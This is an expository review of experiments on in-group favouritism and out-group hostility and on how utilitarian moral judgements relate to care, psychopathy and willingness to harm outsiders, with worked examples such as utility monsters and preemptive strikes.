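Böhm and colleagues used two sets of choices to separate selfishness from attitudes toward outsiders. Participants first divided money between themselves and another person, which measured their altruism. They then divided money between a member of their group and an outsider. Their own payment stayed the same in this second set, so selfishness could not explain unfairness to the outsider.

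Böhm and colleagues used this method in five studies with 1,121 participants in total. In four of them, people who gave up more for others also treated group members and outsiders more equally, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. In the fifth, in Ethiopia, the two measures were unrelated.

Strong hostility to outsiders was rare. Across all five studies, about half of the measurements came from people who treated members and outsiders alike (43 per cent generous, 8 per cent self-interested). About 43 per cent came from people who were weakly parochial, meaning that they favoured members but did not go out of their way to hurt outsiders (14 per cent generous, 29 per cent self-interested). Every other combination, including anyone who was strongly parochial, made up the remaining 6 per cent or so. These choices involved small sums of money, though, and people might behave differently if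 they were afraid.

A much larger study, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025), appears to contradict the finding that altruists are less parochial. It recruited 1,850 people online and divided them into teams based on a colour-identification task. Participants then made 58 choices between keeping more points for themselves and taking slightly fewer so that another player would get many more. The odds of choosing the generous option were 4.6 times as high when the other player was on their team. This favouritism appeared in every country and was stronger among people who had been more generous in a separate test.

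But each of these choices affected the participant's own payoff, so the results don't show how people would have treated the two teams if they had nothing to lose. Greater discrimination also doesn't mean that outsiders do worse with generous people. Suppose a selfish player helps teammates in 20 per cent of cases and outsiders in 10 per cent, while a generous player helps them in 80 and 50 per cent. The generous player discriminates more, but is still five times as likely to help an outsider. The measurement problem may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, since the link between generosity and discrimination reversed in some countries.

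The averages also hide people who didn't care about teams. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup used participants' webcams to record where they looked. In 53 per cent of choices, participants never looked at the on-screen information about the other player's team. In a final game, researchers asked participants whether they wanted to know the other player's team. The 55 per cent who said yes gave outsiders about 10 per cent less than teammates. Those who said no showed no statistically significant favouritism, even when the researchers told them anyway.

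More generous people were more likely to look up the other player's team. Perhaps they wanted to help their own side, while selfish players had little use for the information because they would keep the points either way.

### When helping your side hurts the other

A study of football fans by Böhm and colleagues shows how altruism can lead people to harm outsiders. The 193 participants supported Borussia Dortmund or Schalke 04, fierce rivals in German football. Three fans of one club faced three fans of the other. Each participant received 10 euros, which they could keep or contribute to a pool that benefited everyone on their side and took money from everyone on the other.

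Fans who were more parochial contributed more to this pool, but so did fans who were more altruistic. Each attitude predicted contributions after controlling for the other, though together with age and gender they explained only 12 per cent of the variation. The altruistic fans may have contributed without wanting to hurt anyone, since the game gave them no harmless way to help their own side.

Someone who cares about outsiders can still harm them more than someone who mildly wishes them ill. Suppose giving up 1 would make a member of the group 3 better off and an outsider 2 worse off. Someone who weights the member's welfare at α = 0.8 and the outsider's at γ = 0.4 scores this as −1 + 2.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, so they will do it. Someone with α = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 scores it as −1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2, so they won't, even though the outsider's loss would slightly please them.

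Now suppose both people can also help the member by the same amount without harming the outsider. The kinder person scores −1 + 2.4 = 1.4 for this, more than for the harmful act, so they will choose it. Someone who hates outsiders enough will still choose the harmful act. Offering a harmless alternative is therefore a good way to tell loyalty from hatred.

Böhm and colleagues let 425 American supporters of the Democratic or Republican party keep their money, contribute to a pool that helped their own side and hurt the other, or contribute to one that helped their own side without hurting the other. More altruistic participants gave more to the harmless pool, as did less parochial ones. More parochial participants gave more to the harmful pool.

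However, the more altruistic participants also gave slightly more to the harmful pool, after the researchers controlled for parochialism. This effect was about a quarter as large as altruism's effect on the harmless pool. Altruism and parochialism together explained little of the variation in harmful contributions, so other motives must have mattered more. When people have a harmless alternative, most of altruism's effect doesn't harm outsiders, but apparently some of it still does. Neither game let participants cooperate with the other side, which some of them might have preferred.

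### Does conflict make people kinder and more hostile?

Böhm and colleagues tested whether conflict changes both attitudes among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia whose members fight neighbouring groups, often in raids for livestock. They compared 61 men who lived near a hostile border with 50 who lived several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54 per cent of the border men and 16 per cent of the others had taken part in a battle or raid.

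The men near the border were more altruistic toward an unknown member of their own society, but they were no more parochial toward a hostile neighbouring group. Nearly all the men favoured their own side, with 100 of the 111 weakly parochial wherever they lived. Men far from the border might have known about the conflict and resented the enemy just as much without having fought. The researchers also didn't decide who lived where, so the comparison doesn't prove that fighting made the border men more altruistic. More altruistic men might also be more willing to join a raid.

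*Cooperation and conflict*, which reports field experiments in Northern Ireland, adds that cooperation associated with conflict isn't necessarily altruism in the strict evolutionary sense, because people who cooperate might not have fewer children as a result. For example, a warrior might gain a reputation that helps him marry. This possibility matters for Choi and Bowles's model, in which fighters would do better by changing type, but it doesn't affect whether the warrior cares about his companions.

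In their last study, Böhm and colleagues asked 236 people in the United States about five pairs of groups: men and women, meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and opponents and supporters of abortion rights. Each participant belonged to one group in every pair and rated how much conflict there was between the two. The researchers then measured the participant's preferences for the pair with the most conflict and the pair with the least.

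People were slightly more parochial (by 0.14 standard deviations) when they saw more conflict, but their altruism toward their own group hardly changed. Even this small difference is a problem for the original model, in which a person is hostile to all other groups or to none. A meat-eater who would gladly share with vegetarians may be much less willing to share with supporters of the other political party. In the formula, this person has a different γ for each set of outsiders.

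The two studies give the model partial support. Of the two attitudes, only altruism varied with exposure to conflict among the Nyangatom, and only parochialism varied with perceived conflict among the Americans. If the attitudes were parts of one disposition, they should have risen together in both places. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* also describes the evidence that they occur together as mixed.

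### Competing harder with one's own group

In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people competed more with members of their own group than with outsiders. They had expected the opposite, because people tend to cooperate more with members of their own group. They tested 12,863 people in 51 countries with a game between an attacker and a defender. Each player starts with 10 units of money and secretly decides how many to spend on the contest, losing whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left.

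For example, if the attacker spends 4 and the defender spends 3, the attacker takes the defender's remaining 7 and ends up with 13. If both spend 4, each is left with 6. They would have had 20 between them if neither had spent anything, so all spending reduces their combined wealth.

On average, participants spent about 0.35 units more on attack and 0.28 more on defence when their opponent came from their own country than when the opponent was a foreigner or a stranger of unknown nationality. The direction of the effect was the same in all 51 countries. Romano and colleagues call it the "nasty neighbor effect", biologists' term for animals being more aggressive toward neighbours than toward more distant animals. Participants were about equally likely to spend nothing against each type of opponent, so the difference came from people spending more when they did compete with a compatriot.

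Romano and colleagues repeated the game in Nairobi with 552 people from four ethnic communities, including the Luo and the Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict with each other. Participants spent more on defence against members of their own community than against others, but not significantly more on attack. A history of violence between two communities did not change this pattern.

British participants played both this game and one that measured trust. They trusted compatriots more than foreigners and returned more money to them, but also spent more on attacking compatriots. How much someone favoured compatriots in the trust game did not predict how hard they competed with them.

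Romano and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study of cooperation by 18,411 people in 42 societies. On average, people had cooperated more with compatriots, but the average hid large differences:

| How people cooperated | Share |
|---|---|
| More with members of their own nation | 48% |
| More with outsiders and strangers | 32% |
| Equally with both | 20% |

Romano and colleagues class the 32 per cent who cooperated less with compatriots than with foreigners as "nasty neighbours", which is a harsh name for that behaviour. Some of them may have been trying to be generous to foreigners, and others may have chosen inconsistently. Even if the share is somewhat too high, these results make it hard to claim that everybody favours their own nation.

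Competition over scarce resources may explain why people are harsher to those close to them. People are more likely to compete with a compatriot for a job or a flat than with someone on another continent. In the British samples, people who thought they competed more with compatriots for resources tended to show a stronger nasty neighbour effect. How strongly they identified with their nation predicted favouritism in the trust game, but it didn't predict how hard they competed.

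In another experiment, Romano and colleagues assigned people at random to groups of four and let them pay to reduce someone else's earnings. Participants were harsher to higher-earning outsiders than to higher-earning members of their own group. Among lower earners, however, they were harsher to members than to outsiders, perhaps to protect their own rank.

The experiments show that helping group members more than outsiders and harming members less than outsiders are separate tendencies, which a single score for "group loyalty" would conflate. They don't show that people dislike their compatriots, since someone can compete hard with a rival and bear them no ill will. These groups were arbitrary, and nations are large and mostly anonymous, so Romano and colleagues warn against assuming that friends, families or small communities would behave the same way.

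### Giving, taking and paying to harm in Colombia

It is easier to see how these tendencies come apart when people know one another. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, worked in two rural Colombian communities, one on the coast and one inland. Both include Afrocolombian residents and a smaller number of Emberá, an Indigenous people. The researchers showed each participant photographs of nearly all the adults in the community and asked them to play three games with real money:

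- In the giving game, participants divided coins among themselves and anyone in the photographs.
- In the taking game, a coin lay on every photograph, and participants could take it for themselves or leave it for the person shown.
- In the third game, participants could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce someone's earnings by 4,000.

Afrocolombians and Emberá in both communities gave more to members of their own ethnic group, but there was no clear ethnic pattern in whom they paid to harm. This is one of the most direct comparisons of favouritism with hostility, because the same people played the giving and harming games with the same neighbours. However, most participants spent nothing on harming others, and the average spent was 16 per cent of the money available for this on the coast and 9 per cent inland. With so little harm to analyse, Ross and Pisor could have missed a weak ethnic pattern.

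The taking game gave different results in the two communities. Inland, both Afrocolombians and Emberá took more from the other group than from their own. On the coast, the Emberá did this too, but the Afrocolombians were more likely to leave coins for Emberá than for other Afrocolombians. This preference disappeared when Ross and Pisor controlled for wealth, hunger and other characteristics, which suggests that the Afrocolombians had been responding to need.

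Interviews support this explanation. Participants in both communities said that people should take from those who can afford it and leave money for those who need it. In both communities, Afrocolombian households owned on average about 3.7 times as much as Emberá ones. Everyone on the coast agreed that the Emberá were poorer, but inland Afrocolombians often assumed that their Emberá neighbours were as well off as those on a more prosperous reserve nearby. The inland Emberá said they took coins from people who had refused to help them when they were hungry.

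If Ross and Pisor are right, some of what looks like ethnic hostility is a disagreement about who is poor. An Afrocolombian who takes a coin from an Emberá neighbour may accept the same rule as one who leaves it, but misjudge the neighbour's circumstances. The explanation is plausible but rests on only two communities, which also differ in other ways. For instance, in the district around the inland community, the two groups are closer in size and power, which might make them more wary of each other.

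### When favouring members turns into hostility

Belonging to a group can be enough to make people favour it, but hostility to outsiders may depend on an existing conflict. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* describes research by Abbink and Harris, who compared artificial groups with real groups in a political conflict. Members of both kinds of group favoured their own side, but only members of the real groups also treated the other side badly.

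Strong loyalty to a group doesn't always lead to violence against outsiders. *Fusing concept to theory* discusses people whose identity is fused with that of their group, so that they experience a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. They may be willing to die for the group, but they can express this commitment peacefully. They may also harm fellow members whom they regard as traitors.

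Research on conflict can make hostility look more common than it is, because researchers tend to study groups that are already fighting. Ross and Pisor cite Fearon and Laitin's observation that far more ethnic groups live side by side without violence than with it. Böhm and colleagues chose to study rivals, such as football fans and neighbouring peoples at war, and still found little strong parochialism, in which people hurt outsiders as an end in itself.

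Favouring members is much more common than hating outsiders, and usually occurs without it. The two are hardest to tell apart when one group can gain only if another loses, because a loyal person may then do the same harm as a hateful one. Two groups that need the same grazing land can be in this position, while trade can give each group a reason to want the other to prosper. Ross and Pisor cite research by Jha on medieval trading ports, which had more mixed populations than other places but were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950. Jha attributes this to institutions that had developed to protect trade that benefited both communities.

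## Do people who reason in utilitarian ways care less about others?

How much utilitarian thinkers care about others depends on which part of utilitarianism they accept. People who think everyone's welfare matters equally tend to feel more concern for others than people who don't, while those who would harm some people to save more tend to feel slightly less, although many still want to save lives. For years psychologists mainly studied the willingness to harm, which made utilitarians look less caring than they may be.

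### The trolley and the footbridge

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workers. A bystander can flip a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge above the track, next to a large stranger. If the bystander pushes the stranger off, his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Someone who counted only deaths would act in both cases. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, cite research in which as many as 90 per cent refused to push.

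The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory, in which two mental processes compete. The thought of pushing a man to his death produces a quick emotional aversion, which leads people to refuse. Slower, deliberate reasoning about how many people would die leads them towards pushing. Flipping a switch provokes much less emotion, so people usually decide by comparing the number of deaths. Greene and his colleagues therefore distinguished "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, from "impersonal" ones, such as the switch.

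If the theory is right, people who approve of pushing have thought their way past the aversion, which needn't mean they care less. Bartels and Pizarro cite supporting studies in which people with better working memory, or a more deliberative style of thinking, were more likely to approve of such sacrifices. But someone could also approve without any extra thinking, because their aversion was weak to begin with.

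### Patients who feel less

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients whose social emotions were weakened by damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but a neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypothesis judged that all six had impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and that five were severely impaired in all three. The study compared them with 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed.

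The patients answered normally in impersonal dilemmas and in scenarios with no moral content. In personal dilemmas, their odds of approving were 2.81 times those of healthy participants and 3.30 times those of the other brain-damaged group. (The odds are the chance of approving divided by the chance of refusing.)

The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people. The odds ratios in those cases were 4.70 and 5.38. With an odds ratio of 4.7, if a healthy person had a 40 per cent chance of approving, a patient would have a chance of about 76 per cent. In the other eight personal cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients refused just as everyone else did.

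So losing empathy had not made the patients approve of every convenient harm. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives. They followed the rule against harm when it was the only one that applied, but when the two rules conflicted, they had less emotion to stop them from choosing to save more people.

Six patients are very few, and in the hard cases the difference from healthy participants was only just statistically significant, but later research points the same way. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage choose the sacrifice more often, decide faster and have weaker skin responses, a sign of less emotional arousal. Their speed suggests that they had little aversion to overcome, not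 that they deliberated more. By contrast, *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, approved of fewer sacrifices than other people and showed more emotional arousal.

*The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the ventromedial patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A calculating egoist would accept any offer above zero, so it would be a mistake to think of the patients as cool calculators. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger. On their account, the damage leaves people with too little feeling about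 harm to others and too much about their own frustrations.

### Psychopathic traits

Weak aversion to harm also occurs without brain damage. Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students who scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to sacrifice someone (a correlation of 0.38), as were those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical, detached and manipulative (0.35). Students who found life less meaningful also approved of more sacrifices (0.21), but this link disappeared when Bartels and Pizarro controlled for the other traits.

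Psychopathy scores accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in answers (a correlation of 0.38), and most students with high scores still didn't favour the sacrifices overall. The study measured psychopathic traits in students, not diagnosed psychopathy. Several earlier studies of offenders and psychiatric patients had found no reliable link. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that these groups may try to sound normal because their answers could affect how others treat them.

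The correlations also varied with the type of dilemma. In nine of the 14, the sacrifice would save the participant as well as others. In one of these, the participant is a submarine captain who could shoot an injured sailor to leave enough oxygen for everyone else aboard. The correlation with psychopathy averaged 0.27 across these nine dilemmas and 0.15 across the five in which only strangers were in danger. For Machiavellianism, the averages were 0.27 and 0.09. Self-interest may explain part of the link, although the dilemmas differ in other ways. It can't explain the whole link, because psychopathy still had a correlation of 0.20 with willingness to push the man off the footbridge, where the participant is not in danger.

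Bartels and Pizarro conclude that people can arrive at the same sacrificial answer by careful reasoning or because they feel little aversion to causing a death. They criticize some psychologists for treating sacrificial answers as correct and refusals as errors. By that standard, callous people would be among the best moral judges, even though others have good reason to distrust them. Bartels and Pizarro don't claim that utilitarians are psychopaths or that utilitarianism is false.

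### Do sacrificial dilemmas measure utilitarianism?

*Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) argues that we can learn little about utilitarianism from these answers. Some of Greene's original dilemmas didn't even have a utilitarian option. In one, the choice was whether to murder an annoying architect, which neither utilitarians nor their opponents would recommend. Later researchers avoided such cases by using only dilemmas on which people disagreed. But this also removed one of the clearest tests, in which a surgeon could take one patient's organs to save five, because almost everybody thinks the surgeon shouldn't.

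Kahane's main objection would apply even to better dilemmas. Someone can approve of diverting a trolley without departing from common sense, because ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and most people think a moral rule can give way in an emergency. The trolley case doesn't test utilitarianism's more radical demands, to maximise welfare and to be impartial, since the bystander gives up nothing and has no closer tie to one worker than to another. A person who would flip the switch might still give nothing to distant strangers and think that lying is nearly always wrong. Kahane cites a study in which people who approved of sacrifices were no more willing than others to break rules against lying.

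Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested the objection in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*. People who approved of sacrifices tended to be more egocentric and to identify less with humanity. They were no more likely to express impartial concern for others, such as by being willing to donate money to people in poor countries. This remained true after the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies.

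### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

To build the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, Kahane and colleagues started with 94 statements. They asked 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from other people. After revisions, 77 statements remained, and 960 people rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

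Kahane and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways, and found four groups. They dropped one about traditional morality and another about honesty and promises, because many people who aren't utilitarians also reject strict rules on these subjects. The final scale has nine statements. Five measure impartial beneficence (for example, that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one). Four measure instrumental harm (for example, that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds).

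Attitudes about kidneys and torture were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a new sample of 282 people. In the new sample, 50 people scored high on both, compared with about 40 expected if the attitudes were unrelated. This is evidence against a single utilitarian tendency, which would lead most people who agreed about kidneys to agree about torture too.

The attitudes also went with different traits. These are the correlations in the new sample, where those below 0.10 in size weren't statistically significant:

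| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (sympathy for others) | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Subclinical psychopathy | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Identification with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Willingness to put the general good above self and country | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Approval of sacrifice in footbridge-like dilemmas | 0.21 | 0.32 |
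| Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |

People who endorsed impartial beneficence reported more sympathy and said they would give more away, while those who accepted instrumental harm reported slightly less sympathy and scored higher on psychopathy. But instrumental harm and empathic concern shared less than 3 per cent of their variation, so many people who accept such harm must be as sympathetic as other people.

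The scale measures beliefs about what morality requires, which isn't quite the same as how much someone cares. A woman who would gladly give a stranger her kidney, but thinks nobody is obliged to, would disagree with the statement about kidneys. The donations were also imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by being generous.

In a result that is awkward for Kahane and colleagues, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence were more likely to approve of the footbridge-like sacrifices. This correlation was not significantly weaker than the one for instrumental harm, so some people may approve because they do care about everyone. An earlier study found no such link. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording may have mattered, because this time they asked what a man named Adam should do instead of what "you" should do.

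In *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023) tested a French version of the scale on 552 people and found the same two sets of statements. Several of the later studies they list found a positive correlation between the attitudes, while a study of a Turkish version found none. It is probably safer to describe the attitudes as weakly related in the general public than as independent.

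### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

A questionnaire is more convincing if its scores correlate with what people have done. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, gave the Oxford scale to 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 58 similar people who hadn't. Such donors undergo surgery and can expect nothing in return.

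Each additional point on impartial beneficence multiplied the odds of being a donor by 1.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.34). Instrumental harm made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.97, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.68 to 1.36). The donors scored lower on psychopathy and gave more moral weight to preventing harm.

The interval for instrumental harm includes moderate effects in either direction, so donors may differ from other people on this measure by an amount the study was too small to detect. Donors also answered the questions after donating, and giving away a kidney could itself persuade someone that people ought to do it. Still, this is the best evidence that impartial beneficence is associated with making sacrifices to help strangers, and it doesn't suggest that such help requires a tolerance for harming people.

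The study also complicates the link between instrumental harm and psychopathy, because psychopathy scores didn't predict attitudes to instrumental harm among its 119 participants. But those who scored higher on the callous aspects of psychopathy gave less support to impartial beneficence.

Kahane and colleagues describe other research in which people who had donated a kidney to a stranger were better than others at recognising fearful faces. Studies of psychopathy have found that people with psychopathic traits are worse at it. This form of social intelligence therefore goes with care. Noticing fear may lead people to help, or people who care may pay more attention to frightened faces.

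### In defence of the dilemmas

Greene and others have defended sacrificial dilemmas with a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to this research in 2013. Conway et al. (2024) explain in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that researchers present two versions of each dilemma, and the harmful act would do more good than harm in only one of them.

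Suppose someone rejects the harm in a proportion R of the cases where it would do more good, and in a proportion S of the cases where it wouldn't. The method then estimates two quantities:

U = S − R

D = R/(1 − U)

U is the person's sensitivity to outcomes, and D is their tendency to reject harm whatever the outcome. For example:

| | Rejects harm that does more good (R) | Rejects harm that doesn't (S) | U | D |
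|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Tom | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Standard dilemmas include only the cases in the first column, where Nora and Tom look equally utilitarian. But Nora strongly dislikes harm and usually accepts it only when it would save people, while Tom accepts it nearly half the time whether or not it helps. A study that averaged people like Nora with people like Tom could easily find a link between sacrificial answers and callousness, even though Nora isn't callous.

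Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Greene and colleagues (2018) used this method to answer Kahane in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They concluded that sacrificial judgments reflect genuine moral concern among both philosophers and ordinary people.

Kahane and colleagues had already replied to earlier research that used this method. They accept that it separates a tolerance for harm from a concern to save more lives. But they argue that wanting to save five people in a nearby emergency doesn't show that someone counts distant strangers equally or would give anything up for them. Both sides can be right, because someone can choose to sacrifice one person to save five out of real care for the people on the track, without caring impartially about everyone.

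It is less clear how much of the willingness to sacrifice comes from attention to outcomes. According to Carron and colleagues, Körner and others found that people who scored high on the Oxford scale preferred sacrifice more because of weak sensitivity to moral rules than because of a greater focus on consequences.

The role of deliberation is also uncertain. Kahane and colleagues found that enjoying effortful thought was not linked to either attitude on the Oxford scale or to approving of sacrifices, though people can think carefully without enjoying it. In a doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Simpson (2024) argues that reflection also leads people to think they should sacrifice themselves. If that holds up, it will support Greene, because someone who was just indifferent to harming others would have no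 reason to favour harming themselves.

### Why philosophers are different

Kahane and colleagues also gave the Oxford scale to 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy. In this group, the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was 0.75, so one attitude accounts for more than half of the variation in the other, compared with at most about 2 per cent in the public.

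Philosophers are trained to work out what their principles imply, and impartial utilitarianism implies both generosity and approval of sacrificial harm. Someone who has never compared the two can accept the first and be horrified by the second. According to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, philosophers who call themselves consequentialists approve of sacrificial harm more often than philosophers who reject consequentialism, but it doesn't follow that ordinary people who approve of it have the same reasons.

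The correlation of 0.75 is probably higher than it would be among philosophers in general. Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from some centres that lean toward utilitarianism and others that oppose it, so people with consistent views for or against it were probably overrepresented. The correlation was 0.74 among graduate students and 0.78 among more senior philosophers, so there is no sign that philosophers grow more consistent with experience. People who like consistent principles may be more likely to take up philosophy, or students may learn early on which opinions belong together.

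Consistency also doesn't determine which principles a mind will adopt. Suppose a student believes that total welfare is all that matters, but also that torturing an innocent person is always wrong. Once she notices the conflict, she can accept torture in extreme cases or decide that total welfare isn't all that matters. If she gives up the welfare principle, she can still care about everyone equally, like the impartial agent with a rule against harming. An egoist who cares about nobody else can also be consistent.

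Consistency makes a mind's starting principles matter more. Most people who say that everyone's welfare counts equally would still refuse to torture an innocent person, even if their principle required it. A consistent reasoner whose only aim was to maximise everyone's welfare would do it if enough other people benefited. It would be more dangerous to the innocent person than an inconsistent reasoner with the same aim, even if both cared about that person equally.

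## Does utilitarian reasoning license harming outsiders?

Impartial utilitarianism never permits harming someone because they are an outsider, since it gives full weight to every being that can fare well or badly. But it has no separate rule against harm, so it can still permit harming outsiders when the benefits to others outweigh the harm.

An agent can come to harm outsiders in four ways. It may discount their welfare, in which case it is no longer an impartial utilitarian. It may count their welfare in full but expect others to gain more than the outsiders lose. It may think outsiders are dangerous. Or it may need a victim, find that outsiders are the easiest people to harm, and follow no rule against doing so.

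### Discounting outsiders

Suppose an act would make members of a group better off by 100 in total and outsiders worse off by 1,000. An agent that counts members' welfare in full and outsiders' at γ scores this as 100 − 1,000γ, so it will act if γ is below 0.1. In general, such an agent will do the harm when

γ < members' gain ÷ outsiders' loss

An impartial utilitarian, for whom γ is 1, would refuse to harm outsiders unless members gained more than outsiders lost. An agent with γ at 0.05 would refuse only if outsiders lost more than 20 times what members gained. A small positive weight therefore prevents pointless cruelty but not much else. A government that weights foreigners' welfare at 0.05 might send them food it has no use for, but still flood their valley for a dam that benefits its own citizens a tenth as much as it harms the foreigners.

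A utilitarian may also discount a being's welfare because she doubts that it can suffer. If she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that crabs can suffer, she will count an injury to a crab a twentieth as much as she would if she were certain. This is consistent with impartiality, because she would apply the same discount to any being she doubted as much. But she will probably have the most doubt about the beings least like herself, so honest uncertainty can leave them almost as exposed to harm as prejudice would.

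### When someone else would gain more

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose each of 100 villagers has one loaf left. A loaf is worth 50 units of welfare to a villager, who will starve without it, and 100 to the monster. Giving the monster every loaf makes the villagers worse off by 5,000 and the monster better off by 10,000, so a utilitarian should do it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the monster disliking the villagers or the utilitarian favouring the monster.

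Among humans, the same reasoning usually helps the poor, because a loaf matters more to a starving person than to someone with a full larder. The monster is different because its gains never diminish. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, replied that nobody can really imagine a life so much better than any human life, so our reactions to the monster may be unreliable. A more realistic danger is that a powerful group will decide that its own members are capable of richer lives than outsiders. It could then take what outsiders have while claiming to count everyone's welfare equally.

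In an essay on how to treat agents with different values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls utilitarianism "omnicidal" in theory, because a utilitarian with enough power could find a better use for the matter in human bodies. It could turn that matter into something that produces as much pleasure as possible, which philosophers call hedonium. The utilitarian's own friends would be killed too, so this wouldn't be hostility to outsiders. The argument assumes that the pleasure of beings that don't exist yet counts as much as that of people alive now, which not everyone who values welfare accepts.

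### Striking first

Utilitarian reasoning can justify mass killing out of fear, even if the agent counts every life equally. Suppose a trillion people think that a population of 8 billion might one day destroy them, and they can destroy the smaller population first. With a probability p of being destroyed, waiting would lose an expected p × 1 trillion lives. A strike that was sure to work would kill 8 billion, so it would lose fewer expected lives than waiting if p is above 8 billion ÷ 1 trillion, or 0.8 per cent. A neutral observer would get the same answer.

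The threshold rises if the strike might fail:

| What the strike does, besides killing 8 billion | Threat above which striking beats waiting |
|---|---|
| Always prevents the attack | 0.8% |
| Prevents the attack half the time | 1.6% |
| Prevents the attack 90% of the time, and otherwise provokes retaliation that kills the trillion | 10.8% |

In the last case, a one-in-ten chance of retaliation adds an expected 100 billion deaths to the 8 billion. Even a small chance of retaliation can therefore add more expected deaths than the strike causes directly.

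A utilitarian also has to compare the strike with everything else she could do. If the chance of an attack is 2 per cent, waiting would lose an expected 20 billion lives, and a strike that is sure to work would lose 8 billion. But a defence that would stop three-quarters of attacks without killing anyone reduces the expected loss to 5 billion, so she should build the defence.

Small errors in estimating the threat can be disastrous. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent but frightened people estimate it at 1 per cent, they will kill 8 billion to save an expected 1 billion. Considering each threat separately can also lead them astray. Suppose 100 populations of 8 billion each pose an independent threat of 1 per cent. Each strike, considered alone, would save more people in expectation than it kills. Together, the strikes would kill 800 billion people but save only an expected 634 billion,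 because the chance that at least one population would have attacked is about 63 per cent.

### Victims nobody will miss

Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one person for their organs. In a common version of this case, the victim is a traveller passing through town, which matters to the utilitarian calculation. If the surgeon killed a local, people might find out and stay away from the hospital, and six of them might die as a result. The killing would then save five people and lead to seven deaths. If nobody would ever look for the traveller, the killing would save five people and lead to one death.

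To a utilitarian, the traveller's life counts as much as the local's, but killing him has fewer side effects. Outsiders often have fewer friends nearby and may be less able to complain or retaliate. An impartial utilitarian who has decided that someone must be harmed can therefore have a reason to choose outsiders without caring any less about them. A rule against killing innocent people would protect the traveller and the local equally.

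### Can people be trusted with the calculation?

Utilitarians can reply to many of these cases that people who try to calculate when to harm others will often get it wrong, especially when they favor one side. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) found that people's principles can depend on who would die. They asked 88 students about throwing a man in front of a trolley to save 100 musicians. For half the students, the man was Chip Ellsworth III and the musicians belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra; for the others, he was Tyrone Payton and they belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The researchers chose the names to suggest a white man and a black man.

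Liberal students were more willing to accept the sacrifice, and the general principle behind it, when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second study, in which 176 people considered throwing an injured man off a lifeboat, gave the same result. When the researchers asked some of these participants whether they would have answered differently if the man had been another race, 92 per cent said no.

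Another 38 students judged both versions of the trolley case. Each student's two answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), but the principle liberals applied to both versions depended on which victim they read about first. Those who read about Tyrone first were less willing to accept either sacrifice than those who read about Chip first.

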